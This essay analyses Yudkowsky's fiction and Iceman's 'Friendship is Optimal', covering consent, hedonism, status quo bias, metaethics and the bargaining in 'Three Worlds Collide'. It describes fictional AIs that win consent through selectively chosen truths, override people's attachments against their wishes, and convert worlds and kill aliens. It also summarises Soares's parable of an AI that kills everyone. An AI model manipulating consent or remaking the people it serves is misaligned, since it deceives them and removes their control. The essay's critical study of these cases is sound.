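But CelestAI also knows each person well enough to choose the argument and the moment most likely to win their consent. As more people leave, services in the outside world fail and staying gets worse, until the last holdouts also agree. CelestAI then turns the Earth into computing material and spreads through space, where it does the same to inhabited planets whose people don't fit its definition of a human. Most readers will regret the murder of the aliens, but it is less clear what there is to regret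 about the lives of the people who became ponies. A reader commenting under "Failed Utopia #4-2" called Iceman's story the best work of its kind he had read and was perplexed that Yudkowsky found its world distasteful.

Hanna's rule assumes that a person's consent shows what they want. That assumption works well enough between a patient and a surgeon, because the surgeon can't predict which sentences will make this patient agree to this operation. If she could, and wanted every patient to agree, even patients the operation would harm would say yes. CelestAI could get the same result without lying, by telling people only the truths that would make them agree.

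### Happier within a week

In Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a man tells the AI he made to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions, which forbid it to want to lie or to tamper with anyone's mind. The AI calls him a fool who was "almost wise." Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars, young again and with a long-lost fingertip restored. He is with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who came into existence five minutes earlier. The AI appears as a withered old figure and explains that it has stopped ageing, blocked lethal violence and made cake good for him. It has also concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible, so it has sent all the men to Mars, with partners called verthandi whom it designed for them, and all the women somewhere else, with partners of their own.

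Stephen is happily married and doesn't want any of this. The AI replies that it can predict every argument he will make. It knows how people would have wished it to be programmed, but its programming didn't make it care. The story dates from 2009, before Barnett and Yudkowsky argued about this difference between knowing and caring. One precaution requires the AI to die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. The count stands at 89.8% when Stephen asks, and moments later the AI vanishes, leaving everything it has done in place. He walks out under the stars, says his wife's name and vomits on the grass.

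Readers are meant to regret both the broken marriage and the happiness expected to follow it. The AI expects people to be considerably happier within about a week, and it says that Stephen's wife, Helen, won't stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her. A reader who signed as Z. M. Davis found it most horrifying that by the time the men and women could build spaceships, they would be too happy to want to go back.

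The AI has kept its promise not to touch their minds, but it has changed their surroundings so that their minds will change anyway. Another reader called this altering people's desires wholesale, by proxy. A third compared the artificial partners to wireheading, which drew the objection that this stretches the word too far. People often come to like things they would once have refused, as children who think girls have cooties later do, and few of those things bypass a person's ordinary goals. The objection seems right. Stephen's future happiness would depend on a real companion, since a verthandi is conscious and has feelings of her own. His case is similar to the widower's drug, except that the AI has changed his company instead of his brain chemistry.

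The reader who made the comparison proposed a variation in which the AI creates nobody. It only works out which couples would be happier with other human partners, and sends each person to live with their better match, too far away to return. This version removes the artificial women and the division of the sexes, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to the way the AI overrode people's attachments.

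### Whether endorsement counts

One can read a single argument out of these stories, though none of them sets it out in full:

1. The people in the outcome endorse it.
2. They would have refused it beforehand.
3. The change itself produced their endorsement.
4. So their endorsement does not show that the outcome is good.

The first premise is true of Sledge after his operation and of the ponies. It is false of Caroline, and Underhill only pretends it is true of him. Nobody in Asimov's story can endorse an arrangement they don't know about. In "Failed Utopia #4-2" the AI predicts happiness, which is different from endorsement. A widow may remarry and be very happy, and still wish her first husband had lived. Similarly, Stephen could love his new partner and still think to the end of his life that the AI had wronged him.

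The second premise needs a distinction between refusing out of ignorance and refusing with full knowledge. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argued that even a successful future would shock people who arrived in it without time to adapt. He pointed out that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment. Such people might be appalled by a society that let women vote, and their refusal would count for little. Stephen's refusal is better informed, since the AI concedes that people who knew the consequences wouldn't have wanted it programmed this way. Many of CelestAI's customers, by contrast, don't refuse at all.

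The third premise is the hardest to state correctly, because many good changes also lead people to approve of them. People who learn to read are glad that they can, partly because reading has changed what they enjoy. The political theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that preferences people form by adjusting to what they can get are a poor guide to their welfare. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But Elster distinguished the fox's change of preference from those that come through learning and experience.

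What matters is whether people would have endorsed the outcome even if it had been bad. Suppose an outsider thinks that a new way of life is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose also that, with nobody tampering, 80% of the people who try a good one come to endorse it, and only 20% of those who try a bad one do. Hearing that someone endorses it should then raise the outsider's estimate that it is good to

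0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

The humanoids' surgery makes every patient say he is happy, whether his new life is good or bad. The same calculation gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so the outsider learns nothing from the patient's answer. With Stephen's custom-made partner, the rate of endorsement might be 95% if the outcome is good and 90% if it is bad, which would raise the estimate only to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the third premise should be that the change would have produced the endorsement whether or not the outcome was good. With that correction, the conclusion follows.

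But the same test applies to Stephen's refusal. His attachment to Helen also has causes, including years of shared life and a biology that nobody chose. If people tend to cling to whatever they have, he would have refused a good change as well as a bad one, so an outsider can learn little from his refusal. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust his earlier judgement over his later one. We would need a further reason, for instance that he could compare the options freely at first, while someone engineered his later opinion.

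One of the story's readers asked what was wrong with incremental change. He was already taking a drug that he thought of as a small and helpful genie. He wrote that a long series of steps like that might lead him to a life he would have refused at the start, but his desires would have changed along the way, and he didn't see the harm. Unlike Stephen during his morning on Mars, this reader can compare himself after each dose with how he was before, ask friends who haven't taken the drug, and stop. Small steps don't protect someone when something like CelestAI chooses all of them and knows where they lead.

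### Hedonism and the experience machine

A hedonist can accept the whole argument that endorsement is poor evidence without changing their view, because hedonists don't rely on endorsement. They say that Sledge's life is going better because he feels better, whatever he thinks of it. They can also acknowledge that Stephen suffers for about a week, since he and Helen are then happier for what may be centuries. One reader came back to the story five years after its publication to say that if Stephen really loves his wife, her happiness should console him, though he might still grieve.

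A hedonist can also condemn the Prime Directive for the suffering it causes and still say that Sledge is better off. Each operation may benefit the patient, but the threat of operations terrifies people like Underhill, who has to hide his misery. This objection fails if the humanoids operate on everyone at once and nobody has time to be afraid. A consistent hedonist then has to approve, provided the pleasure is real and lasting. Most people find that conclusion very hard to believe.

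In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains and believe they were making friends or writing a great novel. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Nozick thought people wouldn't plug in, because they want to do certain things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality that human beings didn't make. If so, something other than experience matters to them.

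Matthew Silverstein gave the hedonist's reply in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000). He argued that people's desire to stay in touch with reality doesn't prove that this contact is good in itself, since they may have acquired the desire because it helped them become happy. Someone who has learned over a lifetime that false beliefs lead to disappointment will recoil from the tank even when told that it never fails.

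Later researchers suspected that people who rejected the machine might simply be attached to the lives they had. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine that a stranger tells them they are already in an experience machine by mistake and offers to unplug them. One group heard nothing about the life outside, and 46% chose to stay connected. A second group learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 87% stayed. A third learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half stayed. When De Brigard reran the neutral version and added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed.

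In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers gave people a scenario close to Nozick's, and 84% rejected the machine. He then asked about a stranger who, without knowing it, had spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. With no familiar life of their own at stake, 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine with a pill that had a similar effect. About 29% of their participants would use the machine, but 53% would take the pill, so some of the resistance to the machine probably came from the tank and the electrodes.

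These experiments weaken Nozick's argument, which relied on nearly everyone refusing for the reasons he gave, but they don't show that hedonism is true. If the participants cared only about pleasure, many more should have left for a rich life in Monaco than for an unknown life, but slightly fewer did. About half left a familiar life when they knew nothing about the one outside, which is strange unless some of them valued reality for itself. De Brigard's samples were small (roughly two dozen students heard each of the first three versions), so differences of a few percentage points mean nothing. All these studies also measured what people would choose, whereas hedonism is a theory about what would be good for them.

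The experiments make it more believable that the same person could refuse to enter CelestAI's world and, once inside, refuse to leave. Neither refusal would prove whether the world is good or bad.

### The charge of status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of things because it is the present state. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten in both groups kept what they had, though they can't all have strongly preferred that item beforehand.

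In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect the bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity is asked whether it would be good to decrease it. If both changes seem bad to them, they have to explain why the present amount is the best available. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. Their main example was human intelligence. People who object to raising it seldom want to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the right level.

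In "Failed Utopia #4-2", the quantity is how well partners suit each other. Few people would want an AI to make the average couple less compatible, so anyone who objects to making couples more compatible needs to explain why. One good explanation is that Stephen and Helen have made promises and built a life together, and ending that is a harm whether compatibility rises or falls. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of explanation and list transition costs among the considerations that can meet the test.

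That defence applies only to existing marriages. It doesn't show that a world of human couples is better than a world of men and verthandi, and it would weaken with every generation that had never known the old arrangement. Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, the double reversal, illustrates this. They imagine a chemical in the water that will lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment that raises it to compensate. Years later the chemical is gone. If nobody would then want to lower people's intelligence back to its old level, it is hard to maintain that the higher level is bad. When one of Yudkowsky's readers imagined somebody on Mars learning to undo what the AI had done, another made a similar point. He wrote that putting everything back to normal would leave many people throwing up on the sands of Earth, because it would part them from companions who had made them extremely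 happy.

The double reversal test is weaker here than it is for intelligence. People who have become more intelligent are probably better judges of whether intelligence is worth having, but living for years with a partner designed to please them wouldn't make people better judges of whether they should have one, and may make them worse. The test does show how much of the story's horror comes from describing this world on its first morning. The same world would seem much less like a catastrophe if the grandchildren described it a century later.

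### How readers received the failed utopia

Yudkowsky had expected readers to find the world on Mars bad, and many told him that they didn't. Wegrzanowski, one of the first commenters, called it "an epic improvement compared to what we have now" and better than almost every utopia he had read. Someone replied that he was struggling to find reasons not to prefer it. Others pointed out that nobody on Mars ages or dies by violence, and that a few decades apart is a short time for people who live indefinitely. One reader called the change a large Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle, though not a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off.

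The author was surprised that people defended the story's utopia, and wrote, "I wonder how bad I would actually have to make a Utopia" before they stopped. He suspected that some of them were being contrary and would have attacked the story if he had called it "Successful Utopia #4-2". He also wondered what would happen if he wrote about a future he really thought was good. A commenter asked what evidence would persuade him that his readers meant what they said.

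Much of the disagreement came from comparing the world on Mars with different alternatives. Its defenders compared it with the present, including the poorest countries, or with the extinction that Yudkowsky's other writing had taught them to expect. Yudkowsky compared it with the best future an AI could bring about. He wrote that he would probably press a button to swap the present world for this one, because people are dying now and the survivors would have more time to build a better AI. A reader called Steven proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could be. Yudkowsky liked the word, though Steven doubted that this world qualified.

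The defenders were right that the world on Mars beats death. Their case is weaker where they assume that a romantic partner is the main thing people would lose. One reader, imagining herself on Venus with a designer companion, said that she would still miss her father, and doubted that one companion could outdo all of her boyfriends. Another noted that the AI would have split science-fiction fandom in two. Objections like these help explain how 89.8% of humanity could ask for the AI's death within minutes. That figure puzzled some readers because it would have to include many children.

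Other readers objected to the story itself rather than the world in it. In a later discussion, one said the story seemed to assume that everyone is a heterosexual man or woman, and that men and women have no use for each other except romance. This reader wrote that even a five-year-old would ask "what about my friends who are girls", and thought that commenters who praised the world had the same blind spot. Several people asked where the AI had sent gay and bisexual people, but the answer isn't in the story. Yudkowsky wondered whether women would defend the opposite story, about Helen and her new companion, as readily as these commenters had defended this one.

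The story's supporters answered that the AI is supposed to be wrong. They said its crude view of men and women is one way a nearly successful design could fail, and that blaming the author for it confuses him with his villain. They added that the scene lasts perhaps ten minutes, and that a man in shock will think of his wife before he thinks of his colleagues. Yudkowsky said he had imagined that the verthandi had different personalities and that some would move on after a man rejected them, but he left this out because the plot didn't need it.

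The reply works for the AI's theory of happiness, which the story plainly presents as a mistake, but it works less well for Stephen. Early in the conversation the AI tells him that he won't see his daughter Lisa for a long time either. He never asks about her or says her name, and his last word is "Helen". A father who had just learned he wouldn't see his child for decades would probably mention her, however shocked he was, and the AI's mistakes can't explain why Stephen doesn't.

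## Bargaining between incompatible values in Three Worlds Collide

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" imposes its idea of happiness on people without asking them. In "Three Worlds Collide", which Yudkowsky began publishing later the same month, an alien species also wants to make humanity happy, but it explains its plan first and offers something in return.

### Three ships at one star

People in the novella travel between stars through wormholes called starlines. When a nova (a sudden flare on a star's surface) disturbs all the starlines that lead to it, three species each send a ship to investigate. The human ship comes from Huygens, a colony one jump from Earth. Akon chairs the ship's council, and a hooded officer called the Confessor watches over the crew's sanity but may not give orders.

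The first aliens transmit a copy of their archives and leave their shields down, though the human ship could easily destroy theirs. Akon leaves his shields down too. The crew then learn from a translation program that these aliens, whom they call Babyeaters, eat almost all of their own children. Some of the council want to attack at once and come back with an army. While they argue, a third ship arrives. Its crew, the Superhappies, have abolished pain among themselves and want everyone else to do the same.

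The humans estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans do. The Superhappy ship also grows by 2% an hour, doubling in 35 hours, so fighting and fleeing both look hopeless. But the human ship's engineer compares Babyeater physics with human physics and finds that one constant differs by a factor of ten billion. Human physicists had published a false value to hide how easily an ordinary starship can blow up a star. When a star explodes, its starlines vanish.

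The crew can therefore separate all three species, probably for ever, by destroying the star where they met. The crew would die, and nobody could then reach the Babyeaters' children. Several readers spotted that the crew could instead go home and destroy the star at Huygens. That would close the route to Earth and leave the Superhappies free to rescue the children, but billions of people live at Huygens. The Babyeaters reject the Superhappies' terms, and the Superhappies destroy the Babyeaters' ship. Akon accepts the terms for humanity, and the novella's two endings differ in whether his decision stands.

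### Sincere monsters

A Babyeater may have a hundred children, of whom about one survives. "Babies" is a mistranslation, and *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* suggests "preteens" instead. The children have full-sized brains, and they talk and protest as the adults catch them. Their brains resist digestion, so each child takes about a month to die. An AI-generated abstract on a bibliography page for *Three Worlds Collide* wrongly describes the Babyeaters as eating infants before they become sentient. The Superhappies later propose roughly that practice as a cure, so a reader who trusts the abstract would not see what the problem was.

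The ship's xenopsychologist works out how the Babyeaters began eating their young. Their ancestors farmed crystal for food and kept the whole tribe's young in one pen, where there were too many to feed. Tribes raised more healthy adults if they killed most of the young early, and they treated any parent who hid a child as a traitor. The emotions that enforced this rule later came to support honour, friendship and loyalty as well. In the Babyeater language, the word for "good" literally means eating children, and "wrong" has the same symbol as "mercy". With modern technology the Babyeaters could limit themselves to one birth, but they refuse because the sacrifice is central to their morality. When a commenter doubted the biology, Yudkowsky admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens for his story and came up with the explanation afterwards.

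Although the Babyeaters are easy to condemn, it is hard to dismiss them as hypocrites. They love the children they eat. They have lived in peace for centuries, since they accepted that a large group of people can make a reasonable mistake without being wicked. In their last war, the believers in science killed everyone else. They don't fire on the humans even after they have had time to learn that humans don't eat their own children.

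The Babyeaters also compose a long poem to persuade humanity to start eating babies. One of its arguments is that killing most of a large brood speeds up evolution, which helps a species survive, and every species should want to survive. The crew soon see that this argument is weak, because the Babyeaters could have thousands of children each and evolve faster still but have never done so, and they were eating children long before they knew what evolution was. The poem also cites Hitler as an authority, because the Babyeaters assume that nobody would put a bad man in charge of a country. The Confessor still insists that somebody read it, since the Babyeaters wrote it honestly. Watts called their civilisation "undeniably moral" in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* and noted how much trouble the crew have explaining why eating babies is wrong.

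The Superhappies have a single chemical system for genes and thoughts, so they talk by having sex and feel one another's pleasure and pain. When they learn about the Babyeaters' children, all but three of their crew are too distressed to work. One of the three, the Lady 3rd, takes command because she belongs to a tradition of setting feelings aside to help.

The Babyeaters think the other two species resemble the villains of their own science fiction, who breed like bacteria and never eat their young. The humans think the Babyeaters are committing a holocaust. The Superhappies agree, but they are also appalled that humans could get rid of pain and still let children feel it. The Lady 3rd tells Akon that a hurt child doesn't think about what its pain means and only wants it to stop. His crew had just said much the same about the Babyeaters' children, who run from their parents and have not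 yet learned to approve of being eaten.

Readers of the chapter *The Super Happy People* disagreed about how symmetrical this is. One thought that the Superhappies tempt humans with what may be a truer version of human values, but that humans have nothing that tempts the Babyeaters. Another answered that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too, but rank it below their duty to eat children, as humans rank it below their right to decide for themselves. The second reader is right about the structure of the three moralities. But a month of dying is far worse than a broken finger, so anyone who gives suffering any weight has a much stronger reason to interfere with the Babyeaters than with the humans.

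### What the word "right" refers to

Yudkowsky writes in his introductory note to *Three Worlds Collide* that the metaethics he wanted to illustrate is "naturalistic". Naturalists think moral claims are about ordinary features of the world, such as whether someone is in pain or has been cheated. On this view, morality doesn't depend on a god or a special moral substance.

When Akon begins to wonder whether humanity took a wrong turn, the Confessor tells him that meeting the aliens gives him no new reason to worry. The Babyeaters, he says, try to do whatever is most baby-eating, and the Superhappies do whatever is most super happy. Neither species is trying to find out what is right and getting a different answer from humans, because "right" is a human word for what humans care about when they think carefully.

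The Confessor doubts that the crew could talk the Babyeaters out of eating babies, because Babyeaters don't aim at what English speakers call right. A Babyeater who learned perfect English could agree that eating a child is wrong, much as it could agree that a stone is heavy, and still eat the child without having overlooked any fact. On the Confessor's view, eating babies is wrong whoever does it, but this gives a Babyeater no motive to stop. A relativist would instead say that it is right for Babyeaters and wrong for humans.

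The main objection is that this makes real moral disagreement disappear. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals whose word for "good" applies to people who collect a lot of scalps. Hare thought they would plainly disagree about which people are good, even though they use the word for different qualities, because both use it to commend. In the 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar argument with an imaginary near copy of Earth where moral words track different properties from ours.

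The Babyeaters' poem supports the objection, because they believe they have arguments that should convince anybody. The translation also supports it, because the program had a reason to pair the Babyeater word with "good". Babyeaters use that word to decide what to do and whom to admire.

A defender of the Confessor can answer that people may be in conflict without disagreeing. Two passengers who both want the last seat on a bus may agree about every fact. This explains how the species could fight a war but doesn't help much with Akon's doubts. He learned the theory as a child, but it makes no difference to him when he looks at the Lady 3rd and wonders why human doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger. He seems to be asking whether human values are mistaken. The Confessor can only ask whether he would like a life of constant sex without pain or sorrow. "Not... really," says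 Akon, and the Confessor tells him that he has judged and that there is nothing else to go on.

The theory must also specify whose values count as human. Akon's society has legalised non-consensual sex, and he finds the old prohibition quaint. The Confessor, born on Earth five hundred years earlier, says that his generation came close to attempting a coup over the change. One reader of *Interlude with the Confessor* took this as an example of a human value that has already been altered, meant to be abhorrent for the same reasons as letting the Superhappies alter more. If "right" refers to the speaker's own values, Akon and the Confessor mean different things by it, and neither can tell the other that he is wrong. If it refers to what all humans would agree on after enough thought, someone has to show that they would agree on much.

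### The terms

The Lady 3rd proposes to combine the values of all three species until each finds the result good enough. If one species has to change, the others would compensate it by changing too.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are aware; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who don't become self-aware until after the hunt |
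| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of whom they eat just before sentience; the Superhappies' way of sharing thoughts through sex |
| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures | The same extra infants; more complex pleasures, art that humans enjoy and a sense of humour |

The Babyeaters' children would still run, scream and speak simple objections, but they would not be conscious and so could not suffer. In return, humans and Superhappies would eat infants, because they are the ones who want the Babyeaters to change. The Superhappies would compensate humans separately, with art and jokes, for the loss of pain. The Lady 3rd asks humans to accept thought-sharing as a gift. She also makes her own side's changes conditional on the Superhappies' total pleasure not falling significantly. Neither humans nor Babyeaters get a similar safeguard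 for what they care about most.

Some readers thought the Lady 3rd did not understand humans well enough to improve them. One pointed out that people born without a sense of pain can injure themselves badly and not notice. The Superhappies could presumably give humans a painless alarm instead, but she doesn't mention one. Another reader accused her of a double standard, because her own people keep a form of sympathy that hurts them and would rather change everyone else than change it. Akon could have said that humans similarly keep pain because they don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. Her puzzlement at his reluctance is a reason not to let her alter human brains, as is her ship's assumption on first contact that humans enjoy giving birth.

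### Whether it is a bargain

Economists judge a bargain by comparing it with what each side would have if the talks failed. Someone who turns down an offer for a bicycle still has the bicycle. The Babyeaters can't stay as they are by refusing. The Lady 3rd says that they will probably refuse and that it will then be necessary to change them by force. When the human pilot answers her proposal with "No", the xenopsychologist says she doesn't think the Superhappies are offering that choice.

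The arrangement is closer to compulsory purchase, in which a government takes a house to build a railway and pays the owner whether or not he wants to sell. This can still be fair if the owner gets a fair price. Akon points out that the Superhappies have offered humans more than the humans were going to offer the Babyeaters. His crew's best plan had been to alter the children's minds, sterilise the adults and imprison or kill those who resisted, with no compensation. He also believes the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. This is a good answer to humans who complain of unfairness, though the Babyeaters could still complain about both the humans and the Superhappies.

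The price is the harder problem, because the Superhappies set it. The Lady 3rd talks of combining "utility functions", which are sets of numbers that represent how much someone wants each outcome. Take some invented numbers. Ending human pain is worth 5 to the Superhappies. The changes cost humans 10, and they get 2 back in art and jokes. The total is

5 − 10 + 2 = −3,

so the deal looks bad. But utility has no natural unit. Multiply all the Superhappies' numbers by ten and they describe exactly the same wants, while the total becomes

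50 − 10 + 2 = 42.

Someone has to choose how to weigh one species' interests against another's, and that choice can decide the result. Counting individuals equally wouldn't solve this, since it would favour whichever species breeds fastest.

One reader suggested that the Superhappies should have kept improving their offer until the Babyeaters would accept it, even if the Superhappies would not accept those terms themselves. The two sides could have negotiated from there. Instead, the Superhappies made one offer, which they expected the Babyeaters to reject, and then destroyed the Babyeaters' ship. Another reader thought that art and jokes were worth almost nothing to humans compared with the loss of their identity.

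The table below ranks four outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The novella doesn't rank them, so these rankings are inferred from what the characters say and do. The humans have two columns because Akon and the pilot disagree.

| Outcome | Akon | The pilot | Babyeaters | Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Babyeaters change | 1 | 1 | 3 (tie) | 3 |
| All three species change on the Superhappies' terms | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
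| The crew destroys the meeting star and nobody changes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Humans and Babyeaters change, and the Superhappies pay nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 (tie) | 2 |

The Babyeaters' second choice is the least certain entry. It assumes they would be glad to see other species eat infants who can't suffer, but they might well think this was no sacrifice.

If the table is right, the humans are less helpless than they think, because they can bring about the outcome the Superhappies like least. One reader proposed that the crew threaten to destroy the star unless the Superhappies rescued the Babyeaters' children and left humanity alone. The pilot could make that threat sincerely, but Akon couldn't, because he would rather accept the terms than abandon the children. Making the threat would also reveal what the humans were able to do to the Superhappies, who have a much stronger ship and might fire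 first.

### Refusal and the prisoner's dilemma

Some readers argued that refusing the Superhappies would be defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

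The early standoff between the humans and the Babyeaters comes close to a prisoner's dilemma. The humans could fire on an unshielded ship, keep the advantage of surprise and return with an army to save the Babyeaters' children. Akon says he never understood the dilemma until that day, because defecting seems morally right to him even if the other side cooperates. He still refuses to fire, since the Babyeaters have held their fire and he doesn't want to bring war back into the universe.

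The Superhappies' offer doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma. The humans can cooperate by accepting the terms or defect by destroying the star Huygens, and the Superhappies can cooperate by paying the compensation or defect by withholding it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects does better if the other player cooperates. Destroying Huygens gives the humans a better result because the Superhappies would go on to rescue the children, but they would do that whether or not they had meant to pay humanity. The Superhappies also have no temptation to cheat, if the table is right that they prefer paying.

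Those readers had a stronger argument when they asked what rule the strong should follow towards the weak. One commenter on *The Super Happy People* opposed a war on the Babyeaters because the next species might be stronger than humans, and he asked how he would want that species to treat humans. That is a good reason for humans not to remake the Babyeaters without compensation, but it doesn't mean humans must accept whatever a stronger species offers. Someone could consistently want the strong to rescue children who are begging for help and otherwise to leave unwilling adults as they are.

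A rule like that might have produced a counter-offer. One reader suggested that humans be born with pain switched off and be able to turn it on later. The Lady 3rd's best argument is about children who never agreed to suffer, and this proposal would answer it without changing any adult against his will. She might still have refused, because adults who chose pain would still hurt the Superhappies who felt it with them. But Akon never proposes it, and readers complained, with some justice, that he was awful at bargaining.

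### From aliens to machines

The Superhappies resemble a kind of powerful AI that people worry about, one that understands what humans want, wishes them well by its own standards and still intends to remake them. The Lady 3rd is honest, listens to objections and improves her translation as she goes, but none of this protects the humans, because she counts embarrassment and heartbreak as damage to be repaired. If the Confessor's account of the word "right" is correct, her reasoning may contain no mistake that the humans could point out to save themselves.

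But nobody built the Superhappies, and their values were settled long before humans met them, so Akon can only respond to those values. The people who train an AI system still have some influence over what it will value, and they can test it and stop before it becomes too strong to correct. Humans also have some reason to compromise with the Superhappies, who are a whole people with their own happiness at stake. Humans would have much less reason to compromise with an AI that wanted something strange because its training had gone wrong, unless the AI could itself suffer.

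Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people should not count on a machine being even as considerate as the Superhappies. In "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023), he tells of humans who spread to the stars and are delighted to meet other thinking beings, the Ant Queen's Horde. The Horde's drones reply that they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade because the humans are too strong. The drones aren't sentient and serve only their queen, who is sentient. They charge the humans for explaining this. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings care about one another, the drones tell them that this is a human idea.

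The Horde bargains because it can't win, so any agreement with it will last only as long as the humans stay strong. The Superhappies offer compensation although they could easily do without an agreement. All three species in the novella have empathy and a sense of fairness, and the Babyeaters even have stories and art. Akon complains that this should have been enough. Soares argues that a mind might have none of these unless somebody gives them to it. The same essay applies this to AI in a second parable, in which an engineer assures a colleague that their AI's goals won't be simple, and the AI promptly kills everyone and fills the universe with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches or enjoys. One commenter objected that a model trained only to predict would never suddenly seize the world. That is a fair objection to the plot, but it leaves open what a system that did act on its own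 goals would care about.

Soares would welcome a future that doesn't belong to humans if it were full of strange minds with worthwhile pursuits of their own. A galaxy of Superhappies might qualify. That would be little comfort to the pilot, who would rather die than let the Superhappies turn humanity into something inhuman.

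## The two endings of Three Worlds Collide and how readers judged them

At the end of the novella's fifth part, Akon has accepted the Superhappies' terms and their ship is leaving. The pilot loses control, screams and lunges out of his chair, and the Confessor swings out a stunner that he may use only on someone who has gone mad. Yudkowsky broke off mid-sentence there in February 2009 and offered two ways to finish the sentence. In the first, the Confessor stuns the pilot. Yudkowsky left the second blank and promised that it would become the "True Ending" if a reader proposed it in the comments before he posted the first ending the next day. Otherwise, the first ending would be the true one.

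### The challenge to readers

Yudkowsky borrowed the device from visual novels, computer games made mostly of text and pictures that often have several endings. He explained in the comments that such games may pair a True Ending with a Good Ending or with a Normal Ending, depending on which of the two is sadder. He was going to publish both endings anyway, and readers could only decide which one had really happened in the story, so the word "true" didn't by itself mean that anyone in it had acted rightly.

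The crew already knew they could escape by destroying the star where the three ships had met, but that would have left the Babyeaters' children to die. One reader suggested waiting a week before destroying it, so that the Superhappy fleet would have passed through into Babyeater space. Another proposed blowing up Earth's sun to split humanity into separate pieces and give some of them a better chance of survival. A third thought humans could bargain by threatening to hurt themselves, because the Superhappies can't bear other people's pain. A fourth imagined that the Confessor had never really reformed after his violent youth, and would warn the Babyeaters and tell them to blow up the Superhappies' star.

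Several people found the answer Yudkowsky had in mind: go back one jump and destroy the star at Huygens. He had missed this option himself until after he wrote the first ending, and he then wrote the second. When a reader asked why he had thought of blowing up Earth before he thought of Huygens, he replied that Huygens hadn't crossed his mind, and that he saw it was better as soon as he considered it.

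### Last Tears

Yudkowsky posted the Normal Ending, "Last Tears", on 4 February 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a later thread for people rereading the story together. The ending takes place on Earth some weeks after the meeting. Akon stands on a hotel balcony above a crowd waiting for the Superhappies to arrive and change everyone.

A quarter of his crew killed themselves when they learned what the pact required, and he thinks the share on Earth is probably larger. The government won't publish the figure. Many parents have killed their children too, though the children would have been much less afraid of a world without pain. People have hidden all this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it, because nobody was willing to give up that last means of escape.

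The Superhappies have kept their side of the agreement. Their ships, which used to look hideous to humans, are now a shifting, iridescent crystal that both humans and Babyeaters can find beautiful. Akon expects the survivors to regret the dead children far more bitterly once they think more like Superhappies, and also to regret not having eaten the infants' bodies. He is afraid, but he can't understand the suicides, since death changes every part of a person at once. He steps into the capsule that has come for him, pinches his arm hard to feel the pain, and cries. The ending's last words are "And he lived happily ever after."

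### Sacrificial Fire

In the True Ending, "Sacrificial Fire", the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits to the others that Akon was sane. But Akon was honest and would have kept his word to the Superhappies, which the Confessor could not allow. He takes command, which Confessors are forbidden to do, and the ship returns to Huygens to start a reaction that will blow up the star in 3 hours and 41 minutes.

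The crew warn the planet by placing a bet. Huygens has prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price shows how likely traders think the event is. The crew stake nearly everything they own on a contract stating that the route to Earth will close in 3 hours and 41 minutes, and that everyone still in the system will die within the next half hour. Traders abandon their positions and rush their children to the starports.

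The President of the planet's clearing house guesses that the ship will cause the disaster and kill fifteen billion people. She says there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, but in eight hours ships from Earth could take everybody. She adds that nobody has tested the weapon and that a flare might burn the planet without closing the route. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship if she doesn't get them, but her own Confessor stuns her. Just before the star explodes, the pilot shouts a last message to the human species, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

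### Atonement

The epilogue, "Atonement", followed on 6 February, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Epilogue*. The blast will reach the crew's ship in nine minutes. Ships full of children drift around the closed route, doomed because somebody waited to load one more. The crew joke about which goods hold their value in a market that will end in nine minutes. The Confessor tells them that he murdered a girl when he was seventeen and enjoyed it, and that he has been wondering whether what he is doing now makes up for it. When the engineer points out that they have just killed fifteen billion people, the Confessor agrees and calls that "the amusing part".

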